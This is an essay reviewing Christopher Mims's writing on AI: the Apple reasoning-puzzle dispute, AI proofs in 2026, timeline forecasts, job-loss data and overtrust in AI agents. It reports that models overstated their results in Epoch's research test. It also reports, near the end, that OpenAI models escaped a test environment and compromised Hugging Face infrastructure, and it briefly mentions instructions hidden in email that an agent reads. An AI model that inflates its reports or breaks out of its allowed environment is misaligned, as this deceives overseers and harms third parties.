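The clearest error concerned River Crossing. Apple used a boat that held three people for all the larger puzzles, which made those with six or more pairs unsolvable. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the researchers had marked models as failing when they didn't solve these puzzles. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. The model reliably took 100 pairs across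 in a boat for four, but it had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, because far fewer sequences of moves work.

Apple dropped the impossible puzzles from a revised version of the paper. Its researchers replied that most of the models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable. Their point is fair, but the success with 100 pairs shows that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

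Lawsen also objected that a complete answer to a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle is too long for a model to write. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out at 12 or 13 disks. Some models had even written that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, though the trial was small. (Claude wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and according to The Decoder Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors. Its points about River Crossing and programs are still correct.)

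Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist Mims had quoted in both 2024 and 2025, answered the objection about length in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He noted that the models failed at eight disks, where the answer is only 255 moves long and fits easily. Apple's researchers added that the first illegal move with eight disks typically came at around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at about eight disks. Length explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not those at about eight disks.

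A sudden collapse is also less revealing than it looks, because small errors multiply. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish a 31-move puzzle 73% of the time but a 255-move puzzle only 8% of the time, with no change in its ability. But Claude's results fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. If it solved about 80% of seven-disk puzzles, it should have solved about 64% of eight-disk puzzles, and it solved almost none. It must have made more errors per move as the puzzles grew, or stopped working them out.

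Marcus had conceded in an earlier essay, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. But he thought AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and he called the chances of models like Claude or o3 getting there "truly remote". Wanting both from a machine is reasonable, but it is a higher standard than human level, and Mims was comparing the models with people. Mims wrote that "even a precocious child could solve" the puzzles. A child with real pegs can see where the disks are after each move, whereas the models had to write out the whole solution without any pegs to look at.

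Marcus compared a model that answers by writing a program with a student who uses software in a calculus exam. The answer may be right, but the teacher wanted to test the student's understanding. Willison (2025), in a post on the *Seven replies*, said he did not care whether language models were the road to AGI, only whether they were useful once he knew their limits. He found them even more interesting when they could use tools. Marcus and Willison were answering different questions. Apple's test is relevant to what a model can do without tools, but an employer would rarely have a reason to remove them.

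The most accurate prediction in Mims's column came from someone he quoted, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who said he "wouldn't be surprised if these limitations are overcome in practice in the near future". Five months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

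Their system asks a language model for one move at a time. It asks repeatedly, throws out badly formed answers, and accepts a move once it is *k* votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* at 99% and a lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a million steps, so a run of a million moves would probably contain an error. With a lead of four, the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99%. Fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough. But the researchers had split the task into steps in advance, so they showed how to carry out a long plan reliably but left open whether a model could devise one.

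Newer models working alone still have this weakness. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro collapsed at higher complexity than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

### Mathematics and open-ended research in 2026

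While AI models were still losing track of disks in a puzzle, they began to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra question that dates from 1939. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that other mathematicians had confirmation by the next morning.

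The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, took a little longer. In August Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had improved a known result on a related problem. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. He had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

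The model could not have memorized this proof, because nobody had written it before. It may still have used rules of thumb to find it, but in that case a large enough bag of heuristics can produce mathematics that no person had. Mims's April column suggested that the models' design was itself holding them back. That looks wrong for mathematics, the subject he drew on for his example of models multiplying clumsily.

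People contributed to these results. In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. It relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had devised. Quanta Magazine reported that their strategy differed radically from the methods most others were using.

In June 2025 Mims wrote that the latest models had stopped improving at their earlier rate "in areas other than coding and mathematics", the two fields in which a computer can most easily check an answer. In November 2026 *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, described the same division as a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

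AI research itself is a good example. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

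The models did badly at this test of invention. But the task is not clearly open-ended, because a computer can measure how well a training method works. The models may have struggled because each measurement takes a long and expensive experiment, while checking a step in a proof takes moments. If so, models could improve at such research as experiments become cheaper.

Mims was also too pessimistic about the pace of progress outside coding. The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index came from many kinds of freelance work besides coding. AI models have also improved at open-ended work, though from a much lower starting point.

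### Whether models have to think like people

Mims's two columns make one claim about how models think and another about what they will be able to do. The claim about how they think has held up fairly well. Besides the evidence from Manhattan and the seating puzzles, there is reason to doubt that the steps a reasoning model writes down are the ones that produce its answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of these steps had "minimal causal impact" on models' answers to mathematics questions, and that they could remove half of the steps with little effect. People also sometimes give reasons that played no part in their decisions, but they usually cannot skip half the steps when working through a long proof.

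Even if AI models do not reason, it does not follow that they are far from human level. People once said chess programs were "just" searching through possible moves, as a reader pointed out in an online discussion of the April column (uxhacker, 2025), but no human can now beat the best of them.

But chess has fixed rules, and Mims was worried about what happens when a situation changes. A model that relies on rules of thumb may fail without warning when it meets something its training did not cover, as the Manhattan models did. Wider training lets a model handle more changes before it fails, as the random-route model shows, but that model's accuracy also dropped, to 74%, when three-quarters of its turns were detours. Such failures matter more for a driver or a surgeon, who cannot discard bad attempts, than for a mathematician, who can try a hundred proofs and keep the one that Lean accepts.

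### Forecasts of human-level AI

Mims supported his doubts about AGI with a history of failed forecasts. In 1970, Marvin Minsky of MIT told *Life* magazine that a computer would have the intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Mims also cited Elon Musk's claim that AI would exceed human intelligence by 2026. As of December 2026, the best agent still fails at more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so Mims was right to doubt that date.

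Current forecasts differ by decades. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That is hard to reconcile with the poor results in Epoch's test unless most of the speedup comes from engineering rather than new ideas.

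The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a somewhat lower bar, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047. The institute published the answers in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but collected them in April and May, before Claude resolved the Jacobian conjecture or proved the Riemann hypothesis.

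Mims gave no date, only "anytime soon". His headline will be shown wrong within a year or two if the AI Futures Project is right, but it could still be accurate in 2040 if the institute's panel is.

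## AI at work: jobs, everyday use and the danger of trusting it too much

In the spring of 2024, shortly before he declared that the AI revolution was losing steam, Mims wrote a much more enthusiastic column, "I Tried Using AI to Replace Myself". He had used AI for everything at work and at home for two weeks, and he compared the experience to buying his first smartphone. He was convinced that a new kind of industrial revolution had begun, which would automate the work of 100 million "knowledge workers" in the United States and 900 million elsewhere, as the first had automated physical labor.

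Mims's experiments were modest. According to the long extracts in MishTalk's *Are We Entering the AI “Cognitive Revolution”?*, AI suggested substitutes for missing ingredients, wrote a marketing plan for a friend's small business and helped Mims make a logo, in about five minutes, for an imaginary clothing brand for middle-aged men. He found that the paid models gave good advice on tasks that people had done many times and written about online. He was frightened by an assistant he had built himself, which suggested a topic already on his list the first time he asked it for a column idea. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a topic worth a technology column is often already in the news.

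Mims could judge most of these results at a glance, and a bad recipe or logo would have done him little harm. Mistakes do more harm in much paid work, so two weeks of good results were weak evidence for a forecast about a billion workers.

### Tasks and jobs

Mims did not expect AI to replace most people outright. "Today's AI almost always automates individual tasks, not whole jobs," he wrote. Someone still had to coordinate the AI tools and do the abstract thinking.

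In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet radiologists are in such short supply that some hospitals and imaging centers have had backlogs of more than a month. Besides finding abnormalities on a scan, a radiologist checks them against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, explains them to others and signs the report.

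Suppose that reading scans takes half of a radiologist's day and that AI halves that time. Each patient then needs three-quarters as much of the radiologist's time. A hospital could treat the same number of patients with a quarter fewer radiologists, or keep them all and treat a third more patients. An aging population and a long queue of patients give it good reason to keep them.

By the same arithmetic, workers are much more at risk in jobs that consist mostly of tasks AI can do. Mims named customer service, content marketing and writing product listings for online stores as examples. If AI takes over 80% of the work in a call center, the center needs five times as many calls to keep all its staff busy, and customers won't call five times as often just because someone answers faster. When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, workers are therefore protected only if it leaves them enough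 to do or demand for their work grows.

Mims concluded that AI would not eliminate jobs but "people using AI will", and he thought automation had always worked this way. Learning to use AI may well help one person keep a job at a colleague's expense, but it cannot save everyone's job. If all ten people on a team learn to use AI and the amount of work stays the same, the company still needs fewer of them.

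Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Mims that companies often use automation mainly to reduce their head counts, partly because machines are easier to manage than people. He feared "a lot of inequalities between capital and labor, and between different types of labor". Company owners could gain while wages don't rise, and workers who direct the AI could do better than those it replaces, even if the economy as a whole grows richer. The warning was one of Mims's reasons for building his own assistant.

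This column and the skeptical one that followed it conflict less than their headlines suggest. The first described where AI would eventually lead, and the second objected mainly to how soon investors expected it to get there. The original Industrial Revolution also took decades. But Mims did lower his estimate of how useful AI already was. In the first column he described it as being as transformative as a smartphone, and by the second he doubted that many workers relied on it. He had probably assumed that everyone shared his enthusiasm, the same error about adoption that he listed among his mistakes that May.

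### *How to AI*

By January 2026, when his guide to using AI at work came out, Mims was more reassuring to workers. "It's not going to take your job," he wrote in his newsletter about the first of the book's 24 "laws". He added that AI might make people "marginally more productive", which he considered a big deal for the whole economy. In another issue that month, he denied that people who weren't yet using AI would fall hopelessly behind.

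He was tougher on companies. In *How to Ai with Christopher Mims*, the podcast host Justin Brady recounts an interview in which Mims argued that companies that refused AI's productivity gains would probably lose to those that accepted them. If that is right, employees may not be able to wait as long as the newsletter suggested, because their employers will be in a hurry to adopt AI.

The first law is that AI is an assistant, not a replacement. In *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, Mims quoted the book's explanation that "insurmountable limitations" mean today's AI almost always needs human supervision. He compared today's AI to the steam drill, a power tool that changed industry but that nobody would call a robot. Other laws are that people should give AI the tasks they like least, and that AI isn't creative but can help people be creative.

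Another law is that AI "can't create finished products, but it's great at prototypes". In the same newsletter issue, published before the book was in stores, Mims quoted his latest Journal column, in which he reported that users of Claude Code had found a way to make "finished, bug-free programs without human intervention". He presented this as an example of "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can already do and what most people do with it. "Bug-free" was probably too generous, but the law was already doubtful for software. Given the latest scores on the Remote Labor Index, it now looks wrong for much other work too.

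"AI is a feature, not a product" has fared better, although ChatGPT is a large exception. Mims told IT Brew, in *What's the best way to adapt to AI?* (2026), that companies would not soon cancel their software subscriptions and let employees "vibe code" replacements by describing programs in plain language for AI to write. Someone would still have to own the data, keep it secure and supply the program to the whole company. He did expect companies' own developers and early adopters to build custom tools that were impossible before.

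Penguin Random House's page for *How to AI* tells readers not to fear AI because it is "merely software". In a sponsored interview, SmartBrief's *"How To AI" author Christopher Mims makes AI approachable for business leaders*, Mims similarly said that the old rules of software still apply: bad data produces bad results, and a company in a regulated industry is responsible for any bias in its systems. This is sensible advice for a manager who thinks AI is magic, but a language model can ignore a clear instruction, unlike a spreadsheet, which applies the formula its user typed. Mims had himself quoted an engineer in 2025 who found models bad at following explicit instructions.

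Mims's preferred name for the technology, "simulated intelligence", is a better warning. He wanted it to remind readers that AI can seem to think as they do while being "something very different from us", according to a review on the legal-research site LLRX. The reviewer concluded that lawyers should treat whatever AI writes as a draft. The name is less helpful as a guide to what AI can achieve, since Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a real proof even if the intelligence behind it was simulated.

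Much of the book describes cases from real businesses. At Clorox, which makes bleach and other household goods, the marketing team used AI to suggest new products and generate advertisements. A reader named Christine, reviewing *How to AI*, concluded from this case that AI images were already good enough for advertising. An advertisement is a finished product, so this case is also hard to reconcile with the law about prototypes, unless people at Clorox reworked the images first.

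Above all, Mims tells readers not to trust AI and always to verify its work. He told SmartBrief that a person has to review the output because "hallucination never goes away". Whether AI saves time depends on how long the review takes. If a lawyer needs an hour to write a summary, and AI writes one in a minute that takes 15 minutes to check, the lawyer saves 44 minutes. If checking means rereading every document in the case, the lawyer may save nothing. Checking is also hardest for beginners, who need AI most but can't easily spot a mistake that sounds expert.

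Kirkus Reviews called Mims's book *How to AI* "a must-read" and found no faults. LLRX considered the explanation of hallucinations a highlight and thought the book's clear focus on basic principles would help it last longer than most books on AI. The praise on the publisher's page is less independent, since it includes quotes from Melanie Mitchell and Ethan Mollick, whom Mims has used as experts in his columns, and from the chief executives of Salesforce, Box and Docusign, software companies that stand to gain if more businesses use AI.

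Ordinary readers were more critical, though about two-thirds of the 78 who rated it gave it four or five stars. Rusty Posey found plenty of history but too little of "the practical how", and Tolu Fatogbe wanted a guide but got "lots of unrelatable case studies". Another reader, who liked it, predicted it would be out of date "in about 10 minutes". That prediction was nearly right about the law on finished products.

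### Jobs in late 2026

Unemployment figures so far support Mims's view. The American rate fell to 4% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). If AI had left large numbers of people out of work and looking for jobs, the rate would be much higher.

The unemployment rate is a poor measure of subtler changes. It counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work, so it can fall when they give up. In November employers cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and the labor force shrank by 178,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The rate also counts a graduate who wanted to be a designer but took a job in a café as employed. Lower immigration means the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment down.

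Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That count leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill. Goldman's model, which tries to estimate the whole effect, put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. American employers have added an average of 71,000 jobs a month this year, so the loss is noticeable but far from a collapse.

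The count may also include layoffs that AI did not cause. A chief executive who has to cut staff may prefer to cite new technology rather than admit that sales are weak. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cautions against blaming the layoffs solely on automation, because there is still little evidence that AI makes workplaces more productive. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, said in April that companies are spending the money for these jobs on AI, whether or not it replaces the workers. People could therefore lose their jobs because of AI even if it cannot do their work.

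Some of the money pays construction workers. Goldman estimates that data center construction jobs have risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the usual trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this number would be a mistake because the two figures measure different things. The construction jobs also end when the data centers are finished, and they do little to help a laid-off copywriter in another state.

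Goldman finds job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology roles. Mims named customer service and content marketing as vulnerable in 2024, so his idea that a job's risk depends on how many of its tasks AI can do has been a good guide to where the losses would occur.

Mims's promise that AI is "not going to take your job" is less reassuring to people without one. Unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers in general. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study from August 2026, which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Estimates like this depend on what the researchers think would have happened without AI, but the direction agrees with Goldman's data. The promise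 is also hard to reconcile with what Mims acknowledged to Brady, that AI might disrupt entry-level hiring and that some jobs in concept art were disappearing.

The worst job losses from AI may only be delayed. Challenger's firm counted a record 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Goldman expects the current market, in which companies neither hire nor fire many people, to last another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have in the past saved layoffs from automation for downturns, and the bank thinks AI could displace one worker in 11, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). The first recession in which companies have capable AI agents will therefore test Mims's optimism much better than a year of growth.

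Mims is optimistic even about programmers, whose work AI has changed most. He told IT Brew in March that conditions were "really brutal", but that in the long run there would be more programmers and IT workers, even with AI writing most of the code. People would specify what a program should do, design its structure and evaluate the result. He made a similar argument about automation in 2016, using bank tellers as his example. This argument has a good historical record, but it holds only if machines keep leaving people valuable work. Cash machines never took over the rest of a teller's job, whereas AI models are also getting better at designing and checking software.

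### Trusting AI too much

Mims has worried less about AI becoming too powerful than about people thinking it already is. In the June 2025 column about Apple's puzzles, which Bownds reprinted, he wrote that one of AI's biggest dangers is that people overestimate it, and trust and rely on it too much. They then depend on it in the situations where a failure does the most harm. He noted that the federal government was using AI in its restructuring, armed forces were using it to become more lethal and schools were entrusting children's education to it, often with unknown consequences.

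Mims's source Jorge Ortiz, an engineering professor at Rutgers, said that ideas from AI still need a lot of auditing, and that anyone doing their taxes should use something like TurboTax rather than ChatGPT. Tax software applies rules that its makers wrote and can test. A chatbot may give the right answer most of the time, which makes users less likely to check for wrong ones.

In March 2026 Mims extended the warning to AI agents. Willison (2026) quoted his prediction that the decision to "give AI total control of my computer and therefore my entire life" would look very foolish in retrospect. Mims compared the people doing it to the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon holding up a picture of his Bored Ape, one of a series of cartoon apes that sold as digital collectibles for huge sums before their prices collapsed.

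There is a good case for giving an agent broad access. If it can read email, open files and use a browser without asking permission at each step, it can finish an errand without its owner staying at the screen. Mims accepts part of this case. In the SmartBrief interview, he advised business leaders to ask an engineer which outsourced repetitive tasks an agent could do instead, and the Claude Code users he admired in January got their results by letting the AI work on its own.

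His objection to *total* control is a strong one. A programmer who lets an agent work in a folder of code can delete the folder if something goes wrong, but a bank transfer or an email to the whole company is harder to undo. An agent that reads its owner's email also reads messages from strangers, who can hide instructions in them. Giving an agent a separate account, with only the files it needs for one task, keeps much of the benefit with far less risk.

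It can be hard to keep an agent within limits. In July 2026, during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to European regulators. This was a laboratory test of hacking, so it is weak evidence of how often an assistant would misbehave on a home computer. But if a leading developer could not keep its models inside an environment built for testing them, a person who gives an agent every password has little reason to expect to control it better.

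The incident also exposes a gap in Mims's 2025 warning that people would expect too much of AI and be let down. OpenAI's models did something nobody wanted, and did it well enough to break into another company's systems. Mims came close to this point in the IT Brew interview, when he said that AI is useful to hackers because breaking into a network takes persistence. "They don't have to be very smart as long as they can be tireless," he said of the models. People who have learned from him to think of AI as an unreliable assistant may be well prepared for its mistakes but badly prepared for it to be good at something nobody wanted it to do.
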